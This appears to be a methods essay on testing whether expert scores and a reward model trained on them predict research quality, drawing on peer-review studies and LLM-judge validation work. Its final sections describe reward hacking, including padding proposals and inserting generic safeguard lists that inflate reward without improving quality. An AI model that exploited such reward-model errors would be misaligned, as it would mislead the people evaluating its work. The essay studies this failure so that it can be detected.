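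Before any project starts, the laboratory gives someone outside the team a dated copy of all the scores, so that nobody can later drop an expert whose predictions turned out wrong. It also hands over an analysis plan that covers unfinished projects. In their study of research ideas, Si and colleagues excluded one project that they had ended because the idea was too vague to carry out. The laboratory would instead give such a proposal the lowest possible outcome, since accurate scores should have predicted the failure. It leaves out projects that stop for reasons unrelated to the proposal, such as a researcher changing jobs.

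### Noise in the scores and the outcome

Suppose the experts' average scores have a reliability of 0.83 and correlate at 0.35 with the outcome. The outcome is the average of four reviews of a finished project, with a reliability of 0.6. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.35 / √(0.83 × 0.6) = 0.50.

But the laboratory will use the experts' actual, noisy scores, so it should also calculate the correlation corrected only for noise in the outcome. This is 0.35 / √0.6 = 0.45, about half the maximum of 0.91 set by the scores' reliability.

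With only 30 projects, the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.63. Correcting both ends gives −0.02 to 0.89, so the correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The laboratory would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.56 if shared error made up 0.6 of the 1.6 units of item variance, and about 0.25 if it made up 1.4. Both values are well within the uncorrected interval, so the laboratory still can't tell whether the differences in its experts' ratings mostly reflect quality or shared error.

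The corrected figure also depends on the outcome's reliability, which is hard to measure. The figure would be 0.61 if the reliability were 0.4, and 0.43 if it were 0.8. Agreement between the four reviewers overstates the reliability, because they all read the work of the same team, and a skilled team can get good results from a weak proposal. Having a second team carry out six of the proposals would cost about $17,000 and give a rough idea of how much the team affects the outcome.

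Collecting eight reviews per project instead of four would be cheaper, at an extra $6,000, and would raise the outcome's reliability from 0.6 to 0.75. But the expected correlation would rise only from 0.35 to 0.39, and the interval would be almost as wide, because its width depends mainly on the number of projects.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If an expert who scored a proposal also reviewed the finished project, the same personal preference would affect both measures, and the correction would inflate a correlation that was already too high.

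### Outcomes seen only for selected items

The laboratory picks ten proposals at random from each third of the scores, instead of carrying out the 30 that scored highest. The top 30 would have similar scores, and small differences in score can't predict much. This effect is called range restriction. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in the top quarter is only 0.49 times that across all proposals, and a correlation of 0.35 would fall to 0.18. The laboratory would then need about 240 projects instead of 62 to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

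*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) recounts a famous example from pilot selection. Psychologist Thorndike's screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in pilot training, but the correlation was only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. If scores and success followed bell curves, range restriction alone should have lowered the correlation to about 0.34, so something else, perhaps chance, must have contributed.

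A team that has outcomes only for selected items can estimate the correlation over the full range:

full-range r = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected items, and k is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by that of the selected scores. For the laboratory's top quarter, k is about 2.03, and the formula corrects 0.18 back to 0.35. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line over the whole range and that items were selected on the score alone.

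Funders often break the second assumption. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications to NIH, which funded 17.4% of them. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone. Staff chose these applications because they looked promising, so they are probably better than others with the same scores. This makes poor scores look less informative than they are. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores.

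### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the papers (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they both accepted only 22 of the same papers. These counts give a kappa of 0.33, and the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55.

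Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores of all the papers they could trace with the logarithm of their later citation counts. Taking logarithms stops a few highly cited papers from dominating the result.

| | Papers | Correlation of score with citations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 414 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Rejected but traced later | 680 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Srinivasan and Morgenstern think range restriction probably explains the low correlation among accepted papers.

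A rough calculation partly supports them. If the same linear relationship between score and outcome held for all submissions, and the score alone decided acceptance, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.29 for all papers and 0.15 for accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower, but its interval just reaches 0.15. Range restriction could therefore explain much of the difference between the two groups, and chance the rest. Reviewers may still be somewhat worse at ranking strong papers than weak ones.

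Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers, so their sample is incomplete. Some of the rejected papers they found had done very well, and the most cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Two other questions on the review form predicted citations among accepted papers better than the quality score did. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers find these papers easier to cite. The two committees' confidence scores for the same paper correlated at 0.39, so confidence seems to reflect something about the paper. But the laboratory shouldn't reward proposals for making experts feel confident, because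 a language model could learn to write clearly about a bad idea.

### Do NIH scores predict productivity?

Range restriction is also central to a dispute about NIH grants. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, linked more than 130,000 funded grants to later publications, citations and patents. Grants scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after they controlled for the applicants' earlier work, career stage and institution.

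*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If you took one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the first would have the better score about 54% of the time.

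Both findings can be true, because Fang and colleagues looked at a narrower range and their 1% describes how well a score predicts the citations of a single grant. The average differences in their data are still substantial. Each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant ranked ten points worse would have about 96 fewer on average, when the median grant had about 128. But citation totals vary so much that scores predict them poorly for any one grant. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

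Fang and colleagues point out that part of the relationship between scores and citations may have nothing to do with the reviewers' judgement. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so more recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications, and NIH could choose among them by lottery. This would also help test the scores, because the funded projects would be a random sample of the top 20%. It still wouldn't show whether reviewers were right to reject the other 80%.

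### Scores that help cause the outcome

A high score can help cause the success it predicts, which is called outcome contamination. Suppose a conference accepts the top-scoring quarter of papers, and acceptance doubles a paper's citations. If citations otherwise typically vary by a factor of four in either direction, the scores would correlate at about 0.16 with the logarithm of citations even if they had nothing to do with quality.

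*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) explains that we can't separate the reviewers' skill from the visibility that acceptance brings unless a conference accepts some papers at random. Comparing accepted papers only with one another, and rejected papers only with one another, removes most of the visibility advantage. In the example, the correlation within each group would be zero. However, each group has a narrower range of scores than the full set. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) takes this approach when it compares ways of choosing among papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected.

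Peer review can affect citations even before a decision on the paper. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined whether researchers who see an invitation to review a paper later cite its author more. People who open the invitation may already be interested in the author, so the analysis used the difference in how people respond to weekend and weekday invitations. Seeing an invitation led each researcher to cite the author about 0.02 to 0.03 more times a year. The effect is small, but the invited researchers are likely to work on the same subject.

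With grants, contamination can make scores look either more or less accurate than they are. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH cut the budgets and durations of funded projects more when their scores were worse, which could make the scores look more accurate. But staff also negotiated with applicants to fix problems that reviewers had identified, which could make the scores look less accurate because reviewers had scored the version with the problems.

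The laboratory can avoid most of this because it controls the projects. It assigns proposals to teams at random within each team's field, gives every project the same time and budget, and hides the scores from the teams and the final reviewers. It also limits changes to the proposals. The scores could still affect citations if the laboratory publicised its highest-scoring projects, so it keeps the scores private until it has counted the citations.

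### Authors' rankings and reviewers' scores

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested a different prediction. Just after the submission deadline for ICML 2023, another machine-learning conference, they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. They then counted citations over 16 months. For each author, they compared the papers that came top and bottom in the author's own ranking, and those with the highest and lowest review scores:

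| Average citations | Author's top choice | Author's bottom choice | Highest review score | Lowest review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The differences were significant for the authors' rankings but not for the review scores. Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

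For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores seems to depend on a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but its review score was lower than those of their other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, it adds about 3.5 citations to the average of any group that includes it. If it was counted only once, removing it would leave averages of about 24 and 14 citations for the authors' rankings, and 26 and 14 for the review scores. The 75th percentiles, which a single paper barely affects, are the same for both methods, at 21 and 15 citations. The evidence that authors do better is stronger for rejected papers.

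Authors could also make their own predictions come true by promoting their favourite papers. Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded self-citations, and the authors' top and bottom choices had appeared online at about the same time. Su and colleagues also argue that publicity at the conference could not have produced new citing papers within two months. But authors may have promoted their top choices for much longer than that, for example by giving more talks about them.

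ICML planned to use authors' rankings of their own papers in its decisions for the first time in 2026. The 2023 rankings did not affect acceptance, so the 2023 results may not hold once rankings do.

### Outcomes that are poor proxies

Citations measure attention, which only partly overlaps with usefulness. Lindner and Nakamura note that researchers often choose references to support an argument, and cite striking results more than equally relevant studies that found little. A careful experiment showing that a popular method doesn't work could save other researchers years and still receive few citations.

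Correcting for noise does not help when the outcome is a poor measure of usefulness. Two people who count a paper's citations will get almost the same number, so the count's reliability is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the result.

A poor proxy can even make experts look better than they are. Suppose the experts' shared error, with a variance of 0.6, comes from overrating fashionable methods. If usefulness explained about a third of the variation in citations and fashion explained none, the experts' scores would correlate with citations at about 0.40. If the researchers who cite papers favored the same fashions just as strongly, the correlation would rise to about 0.64, even though the experts would be no better at judging usefulness.

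More elaborate measures also have weaknesses. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared review scores with disruptiveness for 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Disruptiveness measures how far the papers that build on a work depart from the papers it built on. Its correlations with review scores were within 0.005 of zero. But this measure put one award-winning paper at the 26th percentile and another at the 8th, apparently because later work stayed close to the papers these two had built on. Huang suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, which may have little to do with changing a field's direction.

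The scores were somewhat useful for predicting citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those that had narrowly missed acceptance typically had about 9 citations, compared with 5 for clear rejections. But 71% of rejected papers never reappeared, so this comparison leaves out most of them.

Choosing items by the outcome itself can create a worse selection problem. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a model trained to predict citations, reports a correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and citations. This correlation was calculated only for the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 papers that had been rejected and later published. Within that group, the average human rating was 5.3 for the most cited tenth and 5.1 for the least cited, which is hard to reconcile with such a high correlation. Nobody could select papers this way when the ratings are made,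 because the citations don't exist yet.

The best remedy is to use several outcomes with different weaknesses. If highly scored proposals get better blind reviews, produce results that replicate, and generate data that other researchers use, fashion is unlikely to explain all three. If they only get more citations, the laboratory should suspect that its experts are predicting attention rather than quality.

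### Carrying out ideas from people and a language model

The study by Si and colleagues avoided several of these problems. It tested 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers who carried out the projects each chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without knowing its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

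Reviewers in the earlier study had scored the same ideas on paper, so Si and colleagues could compare the scores before and after:

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

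Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterward, they scored slightly lower, although those differences were not significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain the larger drop, because they would have lowered both groups' scores.

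The first reviewers had mostly assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method had improved on simpler ones, and their scores often depended heavily on that. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked many of these weaknesses.

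Some AI ideas had also promised impractical experiments. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge the results, and a reviewer of the written idea had praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. But when Si and colleagues excluded the six AI ideas whose human evaluations were dropped, ratings of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than ratings of the human ones.

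The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ideas. Less effort might explain part of the fall, or the AI ideas may have been quicker to carry out. Reviewers judged that the two groups followed the original ideas about equally closely.

Scores given to the written ideas did little to predict which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the intervals are wide (about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas), so the early scores could still have modest predictive value. The fall in the AI ideas' scores relative to the human ideas' scores was much easier to detect, because that test compares the average changes in the two groups.

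A smaller study also suggests that an untested idea can look better than a tested one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten, untested versions. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, though some of those ten might have worked better in practice.

The laboratory should therefore include some of its model-written proposals among the 30 projects and compare their outcomes with those of human-written proposals that received similar scores. If the model-written ones consistently turn out worse, the experts' scores would reward the language model for ideas that look better than they turn out to be.

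## Testing whether a reward model reproduces the experts' judgement

Even if the laboratory's experts judge proposals well, a model trained on their scores may learn something other than their judgement. The laboratory trains a reward model on four experts' scores for 90 proposals. A real team would need far more data. Gong and colleagues trained on 4,479 examples in management alone. The laboratory could instead have a language model score proposals using the experts' rubric, and most of the checks would be the same.

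On the 30 withheld proposals, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.85 (interval 0.71 to 0.93) with the average of all six experts' scores.

### Unseen proposals, experts and sources

The reward model must be tested on proposals withheld from training, because it can memorise the scores of those it trained on. No other version of the withheld proposals can be in the training data either, since even an earlier draft would reveal the score. Gong and colleagues tested only on articles published after June 2025, but they could not verify what was already in the commercial models' training data.

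Comparing the model's agreement with the two withheld experts and with the other four tests whether it has learned the four experts' personal preferences. A correlation of 0.85 with the six-expert average corresponds to about 0.62 with a single expert. If the model had learned only what experts in general share, its correlation would be about 0.62 with each of the six. If it had fully learned the four experts' preferences, its correlation would be about 0.66 with each of those four and 0.55 with each of the other two. Thirty proposals are too few to detect that difference reliably, but during development the team can train several versions, each without a different one of the four experts, and average the results.

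Reward models seem to handle differences in taste poorly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts that conveyed different style preferences, and the best model picked the right response only 49.3% of the time.

The source of a proposal can also inflate the correlation. The 120 proposals include funded projects, rejected projects, rough drafts and proposals written by a language model. If half of the item variance lies between these groups, a reward model that recognised only the group would correlate at 0.64 with the expert average. The laboratory should therefore also calculate the correlation within each group. It should also train one version without the model-written proposals and test it on them, because the reward model will have to score proposals of that kind. As *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) explains, a test on withheld items from a familiar source shows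 only whether the model has learned that source's pattern of preferences.

Sources also change over time. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020, it placed 46.7% of recent pitches in the right journal tier. The same model trained on newer articles placed 58.3% correctly. The older training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the gap. But the model trained on it also assigned the top tier about 50% more often than it should have, which suggests that standards had risen.

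### Comparing the model with one expert at a time

The model's 0.85 looks far better than the 0.44 between two experts, but the comparison is unfair. The average of six experts contains less noise than one expert's scores, so anything that tracks the experts' shared view will correlate with it more closely. Imagine a seventh expert who is exactly as good as the other six:

| | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the average of six |
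|---|---|---|
| Seventh expert | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Reward model | 0.62 | 0.85 |

A fair comparison stays within one column. The figure for one expert comes from the spread of the scores:

correlation with one expert = 0.85 × √(1.93 / 3.6) = 0.62

Here 1.93 is the variance of the six-expert average and 3.6 is the variance of one expert's scores, both excluding leniency. The model still predicts the panel's judgement better than a single expert does, because training on many scores averages out much of the experts' noise. However, the panel itself may be wrong.

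In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations*, Selak, Krechel and colleagues (2026) chose a judge for AI answers about factory simulations. Two experts rated 30 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.81. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correlated at 0.90 with the average of the two, which the researchers recognised as a statistical artefact. A third expert as good as the other two would have correlated at about 0.85 with that average, so the artefact explains about half of the gap between 0.81 and 0.90, and chance could explain the rest. The other judges should also be compared with 0.85, which makes them look worse. GPT-5.4's 0.80 is close to the experts' 0.81 but falls short of 0.85.

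For PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek and colleagues compared each automated judge with two experts separately, then averaged the results. They also report macro F1, which combines accuracy on criteria that an answer meets with accuracy on those it doesn't.

| Compared with one expert | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
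| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. But the judges only had to check answers against criteria that experts had already written and weighted, whereas the laboratory's reward model has to infer what matters in a proposal.

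Automated judges did less well on student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set, while the best judges' scores correlated with one person's at 0.51 to 0.69. There was only one set where the best judge agreed with that person more closely than the other person did.

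Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the fair comparison into a formal test, which needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, see whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' ratings.
3. Test whether the model comes closer significantly more often, with an optional allowance because it costs less.
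4. Repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, used this test with three legal experts and 50 answers. Its judge, which combined several models, beat all three experts without any allowance in its favour.

When the ratings are numerical, though, the test can favour a model that stays near the average. Suppose a model gave every one of the laboratory's proposals the panel's overall average. About 55% of the time, it would be closer to the other five experts than the sixth expert is. With a generous allowance it could pass, but it would be useless as a reward because it couldn't rank any two proposals. The laboratory should therefore compare correlations as well.

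### When several ratings are defensible

An expert who gives a proposal a 6 might think a 7 equally reasonable, perhaps because the proposal lacks context or the criterion is vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies what happens when raters in this position have to pick one answer. It builds on the same researchers' work on toxic comments.

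Suppose experts say whether each of 100 proposals raises an ethical problem. For 30 of them, the experts find both yes and no defensible, but answer no when they have to choose. On these 30, Judge A also finds both answers defensible but chooses yes, while Judge B considers no the only reasonable answer. Both judges agree with the experts on the other 70.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts when everyone picks one answer | 70% | 100% |
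| Agreement with experts on which answers are defensible | 100% | 70% |

A laboratory that wanted an ethics committee to see every doubtful proposal would need judge A, but the usual comparison would select judge B.

Guerdan and colleagues instead have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each item, they compare how often people and the judge include each answer, and they prefer the judge with the smallest average squared difference between the two rates. If asking everyone again would cost too much, a team can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset. In the paper's experiments, 100 such ratings worked almost as well as a full set.

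They tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 30% worse than those chosen by theirs. On toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best. On some other tasks, both methods chose the same judge.

However, the existing data sets contained only one answer per person for each item, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated how often people would have accepted another answer, using the range they observed among the models. The 30% is therefore what could happen under plausible assumptions, and they did not measure it with people's full sets of answers.

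The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when several answers seem right, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Guerdan and colleagues prove that without such a rule, one can't infer from a rater's single answer which other answers the rater would have accepted. For a 10-point scale, the laboratory could ask experts for the lowest and highest scores they would defend, and measure how often the reward model's score falls outside that range.

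### Repeat runs and swapped order

A trained reward model normally gives a text the same score every time. A prompted judge may not, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) had 12 judges score the same responses ten times at a common setting for this randomness. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%.

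The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better response, as judged by GPT-4, a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two responses in another 42.5%. Girrbach and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, its score is 7.4. This score doesn't vary between runs and rarely produces ties.

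Like a human expert, a model can score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), one small model repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and another 92.3%, but the more consistent model correlated less with human ratings. Its correlation was 0.59 on factual questions and only 0.03 on mathematics, so a laboratory should also check each type of item separately.

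Judges that compare two texts side by side should also be tested on each pair in both orders, to see whether position affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but it favoured one position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often. On difficult material, the median share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped rose from 9% to 17%. The laboratory's reward model reads one proposal at a time, so it does not need this check.

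A team that uses a commercial model also needs to repeat its tests after every update. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A uniform shift doesn't change the ranking of essays scored by the same version, but it corrupts a training set that mixes scores from both versions. Rescoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100.

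### Planted errors in the model's test

A planted error lowered the experts' scores by 1.2 points, or 0.86 standard deviations of their average scores. The reward model may use a different scale, so the laboratory compares the drops in standard deviations. It also checks whether the model's scores drop more as errors become more serious, from minor to fatal, as the experts' scores did.

Scoring another copy takes very little compute, so the laboratory can plant several new errors in each withheld proposal. But the training data also contained damaged copies, and the model may have learned to detect traces of the laboratory's editing. To test for this, the laboratory trains a version on data without one type of error, such as omissions, and checks whether it still gives lower scores to proposals with that type of error.

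*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a planted-error test for judges that mark individual steps. The researchers inserted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual mistakes into correct solutions. A judge gets credit only if it flags the altered step and accepts the original, so a judge that flags every step scores zero. In a separate test, judges showed no sign of favouring models from their own family, but each accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw, excluding one model's solutions.

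### Edits that shouldn't change the score

The opposite test changes features unrelated to quality. *Reward Auditor* (2025) lists small edits of this kind to reward models' prompts, such as extra spaces around punctuation, added quotation marks and an irrelevant web link. The laboratory makes similar edits to proposals and also pads them with empty phrases and polishes the prose.

*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests edits to images. The researchers trained a reward model on users' clicks, then tested whether padding a suggestion raised its score. They wrote longer versions of ten suggestions without changing their meaning, and the model scored the longer version higher all ten times. If each version were equally likely to score higher, all ten results would go the same way only about once in 500 tries.

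Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions. They also compared existing responses, where longer ones may also be better, whereas padding changes only length. The laboratory has to test its own model and measure the size of any effect. If padding raises the score by 0.5 points and a minor error lowers it by 0.4, a policy can more than make up for the error by padding its response.

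The laboratory can also test for reliance on style without editing any responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains simple classifiers on style features alone, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of", to see whether they can tell good responses from bad. The laboratory can use the same features to predict the reward model's scores and the experts' scores. If the features predict the model's scores much better, even after allowing for noise in the experts' scores, the model relies on style more than the experts do.

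Gong and colleagues removed much of the style instead. They cut the pitches in their management benchmark to short statements of the idea, without most of the theory, method and claims about the contribution. They then retested two models they had trained on full pitches:

| Pitches placed in the right tier | Full pitch | Short statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (larger) | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (smaller) | 57.5% | 33.3% |

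The larger model got 7 fewer of the 120 pitches right, which could be chance. The smaller one got 29 fewer, which left it barely better than before its training. The larger model did well with the short statements, so they must still have contained useful information. The smaller model therefore seems to have depended on the wording or layout of the full pitches. An ordinary test on withheld pitches would not have revealed this, because the smaller model did slightly better there.

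But compression preserves the topic, so the larger model could still be recognising topics that top journals tend to publish. In another unfamiliar format, where it had to choose the better of two pitches, its accuracy rose from 76.0% before training to 84.3% after.

Some irrelevant features will have misled the experts too. If they score a proposal a point higher when it calls ordinary regression "machine learning", a reward model that does the same has reproduced their judgement, including the error. The laboratory may be able to weaken this bias by adding pairs of proposals that differ only in this wording to the training data and giving both the same score.

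### From agreement with experts to true quality

The experts' average correlates at 0.72 with true quality if shared error makes up 0.6 of the 1.6 units of item variance. If the reward model's scores are that average plus independent errors of its own, their correlation with true quality is

0.85 × 0.72 = 0.61

Of two random proposals, the one the model scored higher would then be better 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the experts' average. If shared error made up 1.4 of the 1.6 units, the model's correlation would be 0.27, and its higher-scored proposal would be better 59% of the time.

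The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. Without it, correlations of 0.85 and 0.72 would allow the model's correlation with true quality to be anything from 0.25 to 0.98. Three models could match the expert average equally well:

| What the model has learned | Correlation with expert average | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| What the experts share, plus independent errors | 0.85 | 0.74 |
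| The experts' average, noise included, plus independent errors | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| All of the shared error, but only half as much sensitivity to quality | 0.85 | 0.54 |

A model can't reproduce the random noise in scores it has never seen, so 0.61 may be too pessimistic. But fashionable methods are easier to recognise in a text than a flaw that will ruin the experiment, and a model that learned mainly to recognise those methods would be closer to the last row.

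Finished projects can test the reward model directly if it wasn't trained on the experts' scores for those proposals. If the laboratory chose its 30 projects without regard to the training data, only seven or eight would qualify. It would do better to carry out the 30 withheld proposals, which also cover a wide range of scores because it picked them at random.

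## Testing the reward model while another model is trained against it

The laboratory's reward model agrees well with the experts about existing proposals, but during training it has to score new ones. The policy writes batches of proposals, and each round of training makes it more likely to write ones like those that scored highest. It can eventually produce kinds of proposal that no expert has rated. A scoring mistake by the reward model that affected one proposal in a hundred before training may then affect nearly all of them.

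Good results on withheld items don't guarantee good results from training. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, cites earlier work showing that a reward model can have low prediction error and still lead to poor behaviour when a policy is trained against it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top reward models, scores on a standard benchmark correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained with those reward models.

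### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model involves no training. The policy writes 16 proposals for the same brief, and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 16. If rewards follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Any part of the score then rises by

gain = 1.77 × (correlation of that part with the reward) × (standard deviation of that part)

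If the experts are mostly right, true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0. If the reward model's errors are also independent, true quality correlates with the reward at 0.61, so it rises by 1.77 × 0.61 × 1.0 = 1.08 points. By the same formula, the experts' shared error rises by 0.65 points. Fresh ratings by the same experts include both true quality and shared error, so they rise by 1.73 points.

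| Average gain from picking the best of 16 | Experts mostly right | Experts mostly misled |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| Shared error | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Fresh ratings by the same experts | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The experts would report the same gain in both cases, but it would be 1.6 times the real gain in the first case and eight times the real gain in the second.

These figures assume that the 16 drafts differ as much as the laboratory's 120 proposals do. Drafts by one model for one brief probably differ less. If the variances of quality and shared error were half as large, the gains in the first case would be 0.64 and 0.39 points.

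### Rare errors and heavy tails

In this calculation, quality rises in proportion to the reward as the number of drafts grows, but only if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, searching more drafts finds more of these large errors.

Suppose one draft in 100 includes a long list of generic safeguards that the reward model mistakes for careful planning. The list raises the reward by six standard deviations, but these drafts are no better than average. The table shows what happens as the laboratory chooses from more drafts:

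| Drafts per brief | Quality gain, bell-curve errors | Quality gain, with the rare error | Reward gain, with the rare error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 6.4 |

The chance that at least one draft contains the list is 15% with 16 drafts and 92% with 256, and a draft with the list almost always gets the highest reward. In over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, but the quality of the chosen draft peaks and then falls.

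The test on 30 withheld proposals would probably have missed this error. If the list were equally rare in that set, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 30 contained it. Training can also do more damage than sampling, because a policy that learns to include the list can put it in every proposal.

### Experiments with model judges

The classic study of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises it, optimising against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. The gold standard was itself a model, so the study didn't measure whether human experts would have seen the same decline.

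Most recent experiments have the same limitation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. The experiments still show how early a reward can become misleading.

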